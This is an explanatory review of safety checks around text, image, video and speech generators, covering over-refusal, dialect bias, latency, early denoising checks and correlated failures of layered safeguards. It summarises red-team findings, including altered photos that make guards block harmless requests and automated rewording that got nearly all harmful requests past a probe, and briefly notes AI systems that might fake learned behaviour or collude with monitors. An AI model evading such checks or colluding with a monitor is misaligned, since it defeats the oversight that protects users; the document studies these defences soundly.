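Anthropic also sets the boundary according to what the model can do. Because Claude Fable 5.1 was more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it in cybersecurity, knowing that the classifiers would block some harmless uses.

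Placement still matters when a check is strict. Users lost more than three times as much help when GuardReasoner-Omni checked inputs as when it checked outputs, though placement made little difference for guards that rarely over-blocked. OutGuard's 7.5% over-refusal rate is weaker evidence that placement matters, because much of its lead over the input detectors came from harmful requests that the generator had already handled safely.

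The largest difference between two versions of one product comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about individual privacy through OpenAI's developer interface but 88% through ChatGPT. ChatGPT added a chat model that could decline to call the image generator, so the difference could come from the extra check itself, from how strict it was, or from both.

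On this evidence, threshold and training explain more of the differences in false positives than placement does. Placement still limits what they can achieve, because an image-only check cannot distinguish the two requests about the spoiled dish at any threshold.

### Uneven errors across dialects

An average false positive rate can hide much higher rates for some users. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image prompts in standard American English. They had a language model rewrite each prompt in five other varieties of English, then compared how different safety components responded.

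The first two components in the table are text classifiers that check the prompt, and the table shows the percentage of harmless prompts they flagged. The other two are PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the encoded prompt, and SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), which steers the image away from harmful content during denoising. For these, the table shows how often the method made a harmless image match the request much less closely.

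| Variety of English | NSFW-T classifier | LatentGuard classifier | PromptGuard | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 3.8 | 20.2 | 1.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 8.1 | 43.6 | 0.6 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 2.8 | 49.8 | 0.4 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 8.6 | 42.1 | 0.9 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 1.3 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 6.5 | 47.2 | 0.7 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English, but flagged those in Jamaican English less often than the standard versions. LatentGuard's largest changes were on harmful prompts, of which it caught 37.3% in standard English and 52.4% in African American English. These extra detections are not false positives, although Kim and colleagues call them over-flagging. They are unfair because the filter applies a stricter standard to one group of speakers.

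OpenAI's moderation tool had the opposite problem. It flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any language variety, but its recall on harmful prompts fell from 30.0% in standard English to 25.4% in Jamaican English, and from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian.

Without safety methods, the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was close to neutral. The dialect versions changed the average harm scores from two image classifiers by less than two points, on scales of 0 to 100 and 0 to 500. An output filter that receives only the image would probably treat these speakers more equally than NSFW-T does, although the researchers didn't measure such a filter's false positive rate. PromptGuard, which works on the encoded text, interfered about twice as much with harmless prompts when they were written in dialect, while SLD showed no increase.

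Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain NSFW-T's false positives on dialect prompts. The researchers added typing errors to the standard prompts until their encodings had shifted as far as those of the dialect versions, and the false positive rate barely changed. In one example, a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 for harm in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English.

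The cause appears to be the training data. When a classifier of the same type was trained only on standard English, its false positive rates for standard English and the dialects differed by 11.5 points on average. The gap disappeared when the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties, and it was below 0.2 points even when 1% of the training examples were in dialect. However, these prompts were machine-written, and real speech would vary more.

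The audit also used an old image generator, and no native speakers checked its rewritten prompts. For PromptGuard and SLD, a poorer match between the image and the request can also reflect a change in style or image quality. The evidence is strongest for the text classifiers, whose decisions the researchers measured directly.

### Deliberately caused false positives

Attackers can also cause false positives by posting altered photographs that a guard will block. The strongest attack in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* made four open guard models block 70% to 86% of realistic requests that included such photographs. It could usually make two of the guards report a violation the attacker had chosen, such as violent crime.

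The near-zero false positive rates before the attack don't show that the guards were accurate on ordinary traffic. The researchers had selected images that one of the guards considered safe, and had replaced any test request that a guard flagged when it was paired with the original image.

The attack requires access to the guard's weights, and fewer than 4% of attempts worked on a different guard. A private guard is therefore harder to attack this way than a downloadable one. Routine image processing, such as compression or blurring, reduced the attack's success rate against one guard from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

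Strict enforcement increases the damage an attacker can do with false positives. If every flag leads to a block, an attacker who alters a harmless photograph to trigger the guard can stop people from using it. If repeated flags lead to account suspension, someone who unknowingly uploads altered photographs could lose access to the service. A second guard with a different encoder might prevent some of these blocks, but only if the service requires both guards to flag an image before blocking it. If either guard can block alone, adding the second gives the attacker another target.

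### Who bears each kind of error

Blocking a harmless request hurts the user who made it, whereas harmful content that a check misses often hurts someone else, such as the person shown in a sexual deepfake. OpenAI notes that some bullying with generated images may be apparent only to the person it targets. User complaints will therefore tend to reveal over-refusal more readily than missed harm.

OpenAI tuned its classifier for photographs of children to treat unclear cases as children, which protected children but restricted some adults. In a test, the classifier identified 97% of the realistic images of children, but 20% of the images it labelled as realistic children showed something else. At launch, OpenAI's image generator couldn't edit uploaded photographs of children, so a young-looking adult might be unable to edit a picture of themselves.

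Among the realistic images in the test, more showed children than adults. In a service where most uploads show adults, a larger share of the "child" labels would be wrong, for the same reason that most blocks are wrong when harmful requests are rare.

OpenAI's earlier DALL-E systems tried to prevent all images of public figures. The GPT-4o image generator allowed images of adult public figures, subject to its other rules. This helped users making satire or educational images, but public figures who objected to being depicted now had to opt out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the broader change as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm.

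A developer can also reduce the harm from each false positive. When the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, instead of refusing. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, but a professional researcher may not get the help they need.

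## Delay and computing cost

A safety check can add delay or computing cost in three ways. The user may wait longer for the first word, sound or picture. The developer may pay for extra computation on every request, including harmless ones. And the generator may produce output that a later check blocks, which wastes the computation used to make it.

| Check | Wait before the first output | Extra computation | Generation wasted on a block |
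|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier, run first | Its full running time | One guard run per request | None |
| Input classifier, run alongside the generator | Only the time by which it finishes later than prefill | One guard run per request | Whatever the generator has done by then |
| Probe at the end of prefill | Well under a millisecond | Almost none | Prefill |
| Generator's refusal | Any reasoning it does first | The same reasoning | None, though it writes a refusal |
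| Check during denoising | The time of the check | One small classifier run | The steps already done |
| Output filter on the finished result | The whole generation plus the filter | One guard run per result | Everything |
| Output filter on a stream | A short buffer, or none | Repeated guard runs | Everything up to the stop |

### Measured times for a vision-language model

Zhang and colleagues timed three checks that use the generator's weights. The cached probe reads hidden states that the generator has already computed. The independent pass reruns the whole model, starting from the photograph, with an instruction to judge safety. The third check also reruns the model, but it reuses the key-value cache, which holds the attention results for tokens the model has already processed, so the model processes only the added safety instruction.

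These are the times in milliseconds per request on one NVIDIA H20, a data-centre GPU:

| Check | Qwen3-VL-8B, one at a time | Qwen3-VL-8B, batches of 32 | SmolVLM2-2.2B, one at a time | SmolVLM2-2.2B, batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached probe | 0.234 | 0.100 | 0.226 | 0.105 |
| Safety pass reusing the cache | 45.3 | 9.9 | 31.8 | 4.8 |
| Independent pass | 95.8 | 112.3 | 223.4 | 150.8 |

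In a separate run on Qwen3-VL, the probe added 0.36% to a prefill of 68 ms, too little for a user to notice. But on new images it caught fewer harmful cases than a safety pass of the same model did, so comparing their delays is not like for like. Zhang and colleagues also timed checks without matching them for accuracy.

Parameter count was a poor predictor of delay. SmolVLM2 is about a quarter of the size of Qwen3-VL, but its independent pass took more than twice as long for a single request.

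Batching helped the cached pass most. The batch figures appear to divide the time for the whole batch among its requests, so they are a better measure of the computation each request uses than of how long a user waits.

Running a check in parallel with the model can reduce the delay it adds. If the independent pass runs before Qwen3-VL starts, the user waits 96 ms longer. If it runs on a second GPU during the 68 ms prefill, and the system holds the answer until the check finishes, the extra wait is only about 28 ms. However, the system then runs prefill even for requests that the check blocks. A probe can't run during prefill because it needs the result, but it adds almost no delay.

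A separate guard with 8 billion parameters also takes up about 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, even when it has nothing to check. The three checks above don't need this extra memory because they share the generator's weights.

### What a cascade costs on average

A cascade's average cost depends mainly on how many requests reach the second check:

average time = time of first check + q × time of second check

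Here q is the share of requests that the first check sends to the second. If the cached probe checks 1,000 requests and sends only the 50 it flags to the independent pass, the total is 1,000 × 0.234 + 50 × 95.8, or about 5,000 ms. The average is about 5 ms per request, but 950 requests take 0.2 ms each and the other 50 take 96 ms each.

If the developer wants the second check to catch what the probe missed, the 950 unflagged requests have to go to it instead. The average delay then rises to about 91 ms, barely less than running the independent pass on every request.

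Zhang and colleagues' averages follow this pattern. On two benchmarks, the cascade took 22.6 and 19.1 ms per request when it escalated flagged cases, and 87.2 and 89.8 ms when it escalated unflagged ones. The lower figures imply that the probe flagged about a fifth of the requests. The share was this high because the benchmarks contain many harmful cases. In a product where harmful requests are rare, q would be close to the probe's false positive rate, so a stricter threshold on the first check would flag more harmless requests and increase the cascade's average delay and computation.

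When a probe decides which requests get a second check, tuning the second check cannot help catch harmful requests that the probe lets through. Anthropic's cascade, which uses 3.5% as much computation as its first system, therefore depends on a first stage that rarely misses harmful requests.

### Classifying a picture before it is finished

Generating an image takes far longer than checking a prompt. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured between 5 and 28 seconds per image for five recent generators on an H20 GPU. A prompt check that takes a tenth of a second adds little delay. A check during denoising can stop a blocked request before the image is finished, which saves the remaining computation.

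It can do so because the generator's prediction at an early step already implies a finished picture. The generators that Wang, Li and colleagues tested use a method called flow matching. In training, such a generator receives mixtures of a clean picture and random noise:

mixture = t × picture + (1 − t) × noise

The value of t runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the clean picture. The generator learns to predict the difference between picture and noise, called the velocity. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step:

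estimated picture = mixture + (1 − t) × velocity

Suppose one value in the clean picture is 3 and the noise at that point is −1. At t = 0.4 the mixture is 0.6. The true velocity is 4, and 0.6 + 0.6 × 4 gives 3. If the generator predicts a velocity of 3.5 instead, the estimate is 2.7. The same velocity error shifts the estimate more at early steps, when 1 − t is large, so early estimates are rougher.

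The generator already computes the velocity at every step, so the estimate takes one line of arithmetic and no extra run of the generator. In a nine-step example, the estimate showed a recognisable scene after three or four steps, while the mixture itself still looked noisy.

InGuard's detector checks this estimate for nudity, gore and a list of protected cartoon characters. It decides after 4 of 9 steps, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20, depending on the generator. Its average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower than that of a classifier on the finished image. Blocking the image at that point skips 50% to 55.6% of the steps.

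Two other parts of InGuard act before denoising begins. One classifies the prompt using the vectors already produced by the generator's own text encoder. It adds between 6 and 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for the comparison system's separate text classifier. The other edits the encoded prompt when the classifier rates it as risky, so that the user may still get a safe picture. To find the words to change, it replaces each token in turn and encodes the prompt again, so a 40-token prompt needs 40 extra encodings. Harmless prompts don't need these extra encodings unless the classifier misjudges them.

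With the full InGuard system, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, equal to or slightly above the rate for a system with separate prompt and image classifiers. InGuard blocked or altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless images, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the other system. The two systems used different thresholds and responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking during denoising.

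### Three other checks during denoising

FlowGuard, the image-generation detector by Yang, Fan and colleagues, classifies a rough picture of only 128 by 128 pixels, produced by its linear formula. Each generator needs its own formula, which can be fitted with as few as 100 examples, but all the generators share one classifier. At step 20, FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two generators absent from the classifier's training data.

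Yang, Fan and colleagues report that replacing the generator's decoder with the formula cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. However, 8.1 seconds looks high for a single picture. Liu and colleagues, who built the Wukong detector, measured 0.46 seconds for SDXL's full decoder on an older GPU. The 40-fold gain may therefore reflect an unusually slow baseline.

Li and colleagues' method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), avoids making a picture. It takes the difference between the generator's internal responses with and without the prompt. For each channel of that difference, it calculates the average and the typical size at steps 5, 10 and 15, then feeds these numbers to a linear classifier. The developer fits a separate classifier for each generator and each kind of harm, using 144 examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones.

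| Method | Decides after | Reported accuracy | Saving on a blocked request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | Step 10 of 50 | AUROC 0.88 to 0.95 | Decision after about 1.9 s, against more than 10 s for a finished and filtered image |
| FlowGuard | Step 20 of 50 | 74% to 91% correct | 60% of steps |
| InGuard | 44% to 50% of steps | F1 up to 1.71 points below a finished-image check | 50% to 55.6% of steps |
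| CSTI | Step 15 of 50 | 92.4% to 95.8% recall at a 5% false positive rate | 70% of steps, 61% to 72% of time |

The accuracy figures come from different prompts, generators and measures, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. Li and colleagues tested Wukong on their own prompts, where its average recall was between 76.2% and 86.9%, but they had to adapt it to some generators it wasn't designed for. They did not test FlowGuard or InGuard.

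Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy CSTI loses by deciding earlier. With step 5 alone and a 5% false positive rate, it caught 88.4% of prompts aimed at nudity and 85.2% of those aimed at violence. With steps 5, 10 and 15 together, it caught 96.5% and 92.5%.

### Steps saved and time saved

Skipping 70% of the steps does not always save 70% of the time. Li and colleagues are the only ones of the four groups to have timed complete runs with and without an early stop, on an RTX 4090:

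| Generator | Full generation | Stopped after step 15 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.67 s | 0.79 s | 70.6% |
| SDXL | 6.60 s | 1.87 s | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.25 s | 8.21 s | 61.4% |
| Z-Image | 62.36 s | 23.49 s | 62.2% |

The first two saved just over 70%, probably because a stopped run also skips the final decoding. The last two saved less. If all their steps take equally long, the times imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 spends about 2.6 seconds and Z-Image about 6.8 seconds on other work, such as encoding the prompt, which an early stop can't avoid. *InGuard* states that its figures count steps and do not establish a reduction in delay or average serving cost.

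A user whose picture is accepted still waits for every step, plus the time the check takes. Li and colleagues do not report how much time CSTI adds to accepted requests.

Whether the developer saves money depends on how many requests the check blocks. Liu and colleagues' timings allow a rough calculation for Wukong:

- A full generation without any check takes about 7.86 seconds.
- An accepted request with the check takes 7.98 seconds, because the classifier adds 0.124 seconds.
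- A blocked request takes 1.90 seconds.

Wukong's check saves about 6 seconds on each request it blocks and adds an eighth of a second to each request it accepts. The time saved equals the time added when the check blocks about 2% of requests. Most ordinary products probably block a smaller share, and for them Wukong uses more computation than running no check.

Without an early check, a developer would usually still run some other check. If the early check replaces a classifier on the finished image that takes at least as long to run, it saves computation even when it blocks few requests. If the developer keeps both for safety, the early check must block enough requests to offset the computation it adds, which is easier in a service that attracts many violations.

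Stopping early saves less time with faster generators. Z-Image-Turbo finishes in 9 steps and about 5 seconds, so stopping it after step 4 saves perhaps 2 or 3 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for the full Z-Image. Some fast generators also skip the computation that runs without the prompt, so CSTI can't make its comparison.

### Holding back text or showing it

When text is streamed, a developer can either hold back the answer until a check finishes, which adds delay, or show words before they are cleared, which exposes the user to anything the check would have blocked. OutGuard's decision time of 0.21 seconds doesn't include the wait for the full answer that it judges.

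*SentGuard*, the text-only filter mentioned earlier, is a compromise that holds the answer in a small buffer and checks it sentence by sentence. Suppose a generator writes 50 tokens a second. Holding back a 500-token answer delays the first word by 10 seconds, but holding back a 20-token sentence delays it by only 0.4 seconds, plus the time the check takes.

A filter can also try to predict how an answer will continue. A filter that looks for harmful text may pass an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", because it contains no instructions yet. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a text-only guard trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are.

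StreamGuard's training labels come from four language models, which each generated four continuations of an unfinished answer. A guard model scored the harm in all 16, and the average became the target for that point in the answer. If the scores average 0.9, StreamGuard is trained to output 0.9 there, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. Generating the continuations takes a lot of computation, but they are needed only for training.

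Kavumba and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. StreamGuard flagged the harm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where an answer has already become unsafe, were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. On harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, the false positive rates were nearly the same, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

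This test counts an alarm at the end of the sentence as on time, although a user reading along would already have seen the sentence. A one-sentence buffer would prevent that, so prediction and buffering work better together than either does alone.

### Live video

In live video, the user sees each frame as the generator makes it, so no check can judge the finished clip first. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes how Runway, a company that makes video generators, prepared for this. For its ordinary models, Runway checks the prompt and any uploaded media, generates the video, and checks the result before showing it. For real-time models, it designed and tested a system with three stages:

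1. A faster input check runs before the stream starts.
2. While the user watches, the system sends frames to a guard model and halts the stream if the guard finds a violation.
3. A final check covers the whole video before the user can download or share it, since frames that look acceptable separately can break the rules together.

The guard in the second stage is CoPE-B, from the moderation company Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time, so it runs about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. A review takes less than half a second on average.

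In Runway's tests, the input check stopped most of the worst content. Borderline prompts that passed it sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell gives two figures for how long these glimpses lasted, under half a second and under a second. The longer figure is safer for planning, because the review alone takes half a second on average, and the system also has to select a frame, send it and stop the stream. At 24 frames a second, half a second is 12 frames.

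Runway could avoid most of this exposure by delaying the stream by a second, as broadcasters do. But the video would then respond to the user a second late, which would defeat much of the purpose of a real-time model. The final check can't undo what the user saw, but it keeps the clip from spreading to other people, which may prevent most of the harm from a sexual deepfake.

### Live speech

Spoken conversation leaves even less time. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o answered speech in 320 ms on average, about as quickly as a person. A safety pass as long as Qwen3-VL's 96 ms would lengthen the average response time by 30% if it ran before the reply.

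In testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. To prevent this, OpenAI ran a separate classifier while the model was speaking. It compared the outgoing audio with the approved preset voice and cut the reply off if they didn't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, but would be lower in real conversations if deviations were rarer there. OpenAI also warned that the system might wrongly stop non-English conversations.

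To moderate what was said, OpenAI ran its text moderation model on transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked replies in certain severe categories. It also blocked the reply if the transcript of the user's prompt contained erotic or violent language. A transcript of the prompt is available before the reply starts, but a transcript of the reply always lags behind the sound. The voice classifier lags less because it works directly on the sound.

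OpenAI's newer GPT-Live system can steer a reply as well as interrupt it, so a safety decision that arrives after the reply has started can still change the rest of the answer without ending the conversation.

The effect of a late safety decision depends on the medium. At 150 words a minute, half a second of speech is one or two words, too few for usable instructions but enough for a slur. Half a second of video can show a complete prohibited image. A developer can therefore accept a slower output check for spoken instructions than for live video. For live video, the input check has to stop more of the harm before the stream begins.

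## Whether the layers fail independently

Runway's system for live video combines three checks so that one can catch what another misses, and many other products do something similar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss 1%, and three such checks would miss 0.1%.

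How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

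### The joint miss rate

Real checks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For two checks that receive the same cases, the share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' miss rates (1 minus recall), and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss the same case if they failed independently. The second term, the covariance, is how much the actual rate exceeds that.

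If both checks miss 10%, the square root equals 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Failure correlation ρ | Missed by both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.4, the two checks miss 4.6 times as many cases as they would if they failed independently, but adding the second check still cuts the misses by more than half. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a second check reduces misses whenever it catches anything the first lets through. The developer has to decide whether the reduction justifies the extra cost and false positives.

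A check can also be useless even when ρ is moderate. Suppose one check misses 10% of cases and another misses 30%, including everything the first one misses. The second check catches nothing that the first one misses, yet ρ is only about 0.51, because ρ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Developers should therefore look at the joint miss rate as well as the correlation.

### Shared causes of failure

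Checks can fail together because one problem disables both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, gives an approximate formula for two protective barriers:

probability that both fail ≈ c + (1 − c)q₁q₂

Here c is the probability of a common cause that defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails independently. If c is 1% and q₁ and q₂ are each 10%, both barriers fail about 2% of the time. Reducing q₁ and q₂ to 1% each lowers that rate only to about 1%, because the common cause remains.

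In a multimodal system, two checks may fail together because neither receives the harmful input. Two text-only guards will both miss a harmful request written inside an image, however different their training. Checks may also fail together because they learned from the same examples or use the same underlying model, like the probe and the safety run that worked poorly together on SmolVLM2.

Two checks' misses can also be correlated because some cases are harder than others, even if the checks have nothing else in common. Suppose a fifth of harmful cases are hard, and each check independently misses half of the hard cases and catches all the easy ones. Each check then misses 10% of harmful cases, but both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5% of the total. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44.

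Checks that work in different ways should share fewer causes of failure. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that among checks meant to stop dangerous actions by AI agents, the misses of fixed rules and a model judge overlapped less than those of two model judges. Similarly, Anthropic's probe complemented a classifier better than a second classifier did.

Dung and Mai suggest looking for shared causes of failure before testing. They compare seven methods for making advanced AI systems safe against seven conditions in which a method might fail. For example, a system might only pretend to have learned the intended behaviour, or two systems might collude when one is supposed to monitor the other. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Representation engineering,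 which finds and modifies a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to only two.

This analysis is conceptual, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It covers training methods more than product filters. It lists possible failures without estimating how often they happen, so it can't supply a value for ρ. A developer could still make the same kind of table for input classifiers, probes and output filters, and use it to choose a second check whose weaknesses differ from the first's.

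### Seven safeguards around a text model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failures in a text-only system. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and later repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-chat, which is also older but refuses more readily. For each safeguard, an automated search tried to reword 100 harmful requests to get past it and draw a harmful answer. They ran each search three times with different random choices. They also ran a second kind of attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

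The table shows the results on Vicuna-7B. The last column covers 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and counts both requests that were blocked and requests the model refused.

| Safeguard | Main attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
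| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Instruction that primes refusals | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |

The second attack got past the guard model more than six times as often as the main attack, despite its much smaller budget. A joint miss rate measured with one attack may therefore be far lower than the rate for another.

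The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording. After the main attack reworded them, the probe blocked none in 300 attempts. A developer who tested only the original wording would estimate a miss rate of 11%, but the rate under this attack was 100%. However, the attack's search could test prompts against the probe, which a commercial product would normally prevent.

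### Three ways to fail together

When people say that two safeguards fail together, they may mean any of three things, which Alotaibi and Ahmed measured separately:

- An attacker can get the same harmful requests past both safeguards, using different wording for each.
- The same prompt gets past both safeguards.
- An attack on the complete system succeeds.

The joint-miss formula applies to safeguards that receive the same prompt. It doesn't predict what happens when an attacker can choose new wording for each safeguard or for the complete system.

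The correlation in attack success on the same harmful requests was between 0.488 and 0.646 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model. When the researchers ran the attack twice with no safeguard, the two runs also tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is small compared with the range of 0.094 across the three comparisons used to calculate it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond the overlap that the requests and the attack already produce.

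Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. After the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. In a statistical model that estimated each request's difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. The drop was smaller with the second attack (48%) and on Llama-2 (34%).

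A correlation that comes from difficulty still raises the joint miss rate, but its source affects what a developer should do. Training the generator to refuse the requests that get through might help more than replacing one safeguard with another, which may not help if users can still easily get the same requests answered.

Pairs of safeguards that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. This is weak evidence of independence because the guard model blocked almost everything, leaving few misses to compare with those of other safeguards.

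The researchers collected 800 prompts from all the searches and gave every one to each safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30 and the unusual-token filter blocked 7. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures were perfectly correlated, but each was also perfectly correlated with having no safeguard. A high correlation may therefore mean just that both safeguards were inactive. A developer can check for this by including a run with no safeguard.

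### Attacking the complete system

Developers often test safeguards one at a time and use the results to estimate how well they will work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such an estimate with the results of an attack on the complete system. In one version, they left out the guard model because it was strong enough to hide any effect of the other six safeguards.

When the researchers tested the six remaining safeguards separately, 47% of the requests got past every one. When they attacked all six together, 57% succeeded, compared with 65% against the strongest safeguard alone. Combining the safeguards therefore helped less than half as much as expected from the separate tests. Multiplying the six success rates in the table would have given a prediction of about 14%. With the guard model included, the complete system let through 2.3% of attacks, hardly different from 3.0% for the guard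 model alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between safeguards. Chance probably explains part of it. A search sometimes fails on a request where another run would have succeeded, and the estimate from separate tests counts that failure as protection. Two runs with no safeguard, each succeeding on 74% of requests and correlated at 0.620, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Separate tests also gave an estimate of about 67% for two of the four pairs of safeguards tested, but attacks on those pairs succeeded about 75% of the time.

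The results on harmless requests are better evidence of interactions, because they involved no search. With the seven safeguards tested one at a time, the model refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests at least once. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. The instruction that primes refusals and the vote over altered prompts both change how the model responds, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

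In separate tests, the safeguards wrongly refused some of the same requests, which kept the total number of wrong refusals down. At least one safeguard refused 60% of the harmless requests, compared with the 81% expected if their refusals had been independent. Interactions in the complete system more than cancelled that benefit, and it refused 398 of another set of 400 harmless requests.

On Llama-2, all seven safeguards together let through none of 300 attacks, but they also refused every harmless request in both sets. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time, so the correlation between runs was too unstable for a useful comparison, ranging from 0.171 to 0.504. This method works only when safeguards sometimes fail, so it is of little use for the strongest systems. The tests also covered only single requests to two small, old models.

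### Prompt and image checks

Checks in a multimodal system can read different material, so they may fail on different cases. The results of OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, described earlier, are detailed enough to calculate how strongly the two checks' misses were correlated. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the 685 rule-breaking images and the output check missed 12.7%. If the checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the same images. They both missed 27, a correlation of only about 0.08. In thinking mode, independent checks would both have missed about 56 of 464 images, and the actual number was 58, a correlation of about 0.02.

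These checks were close to independent on that test, so in standard mode the second blocked most of what the first missed. But OpenAI wrote the prompts to break its rules, not to get past both checks at once. An attacker who could learn from blocked attempts might find more cases that both miss.

*CuRSE-Bench* gives similar figures for five open image generators that share a prompt filter but each have their own image filter. The table covers the benchmark's control prompts, whose harm is apparent without knowledge of a particular culture. A miss is a harmful prompt that passes a filter. If the two filters failed independently, the last column would match the product in the fourth.

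| Generator | Passed prompt filter | Passed image filter | Product | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 92.1% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| SD3.5-M | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| SD3.5-LT | 92.1% | 91.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.1% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

Four of the five generators let through slightly more than they would if the two filters failed independently. The correlation was about 0.3 for SD3.5-M and about −0.1 for SD3.5-LT. This difference probably depends on a handful of prompts. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 140 prompts. If that was the sample size, four prompts were blocked by both filters on SD3.5-M and none were on SD3.5-LT.

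We can learn even less about the correlation from the prompts with culturally specific harm. On SD v1.5, each filter passed 98.9% of them, so the share passing both had to lie between 97.8%, if the filters never blocked the same prompt, and 98.9%, if they always did. It was 97.8%, which matches independence, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of 180 prompts in which each filter blocked only two. Whatever the value of ρ, two filters that each miss nearly all harmful prompts will still miss nearly all of them when combined.

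### Harm that neither filter recognises

Culturally specific harm gets past both filters because the prompt and the picture each look ordinary. One prompt in *CuRSE-Bench* describes a man in a bright green cap posing beside his wife and her colleague. In part of East Asia, the green cap is an insult meaning that a man's wife is unfaithful. The prompt contains no word that a general filter would flag, and the picture contains no nudity or violence. Using separate filters for the text and the image doesn't help if neither has learned what the cap means.

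Language models judged culturally specific prompts to be more harmful when they had information about the relevant region. Their average harm score was 7.74 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.92 for a judge without that information. Both kinds of judge gave the control prompts almost the same scores. When the researchers gave the judge of East Asian prompts information about Europe instead, its average score fell to 7.16, below the 7.45 from a judge with no regional information. Adding a check with the wrong regional knowledge may therefore do little to catch such prompts. The researchers told all the judges which category of harm to look for, so a judge without regional information might miss more in practice.

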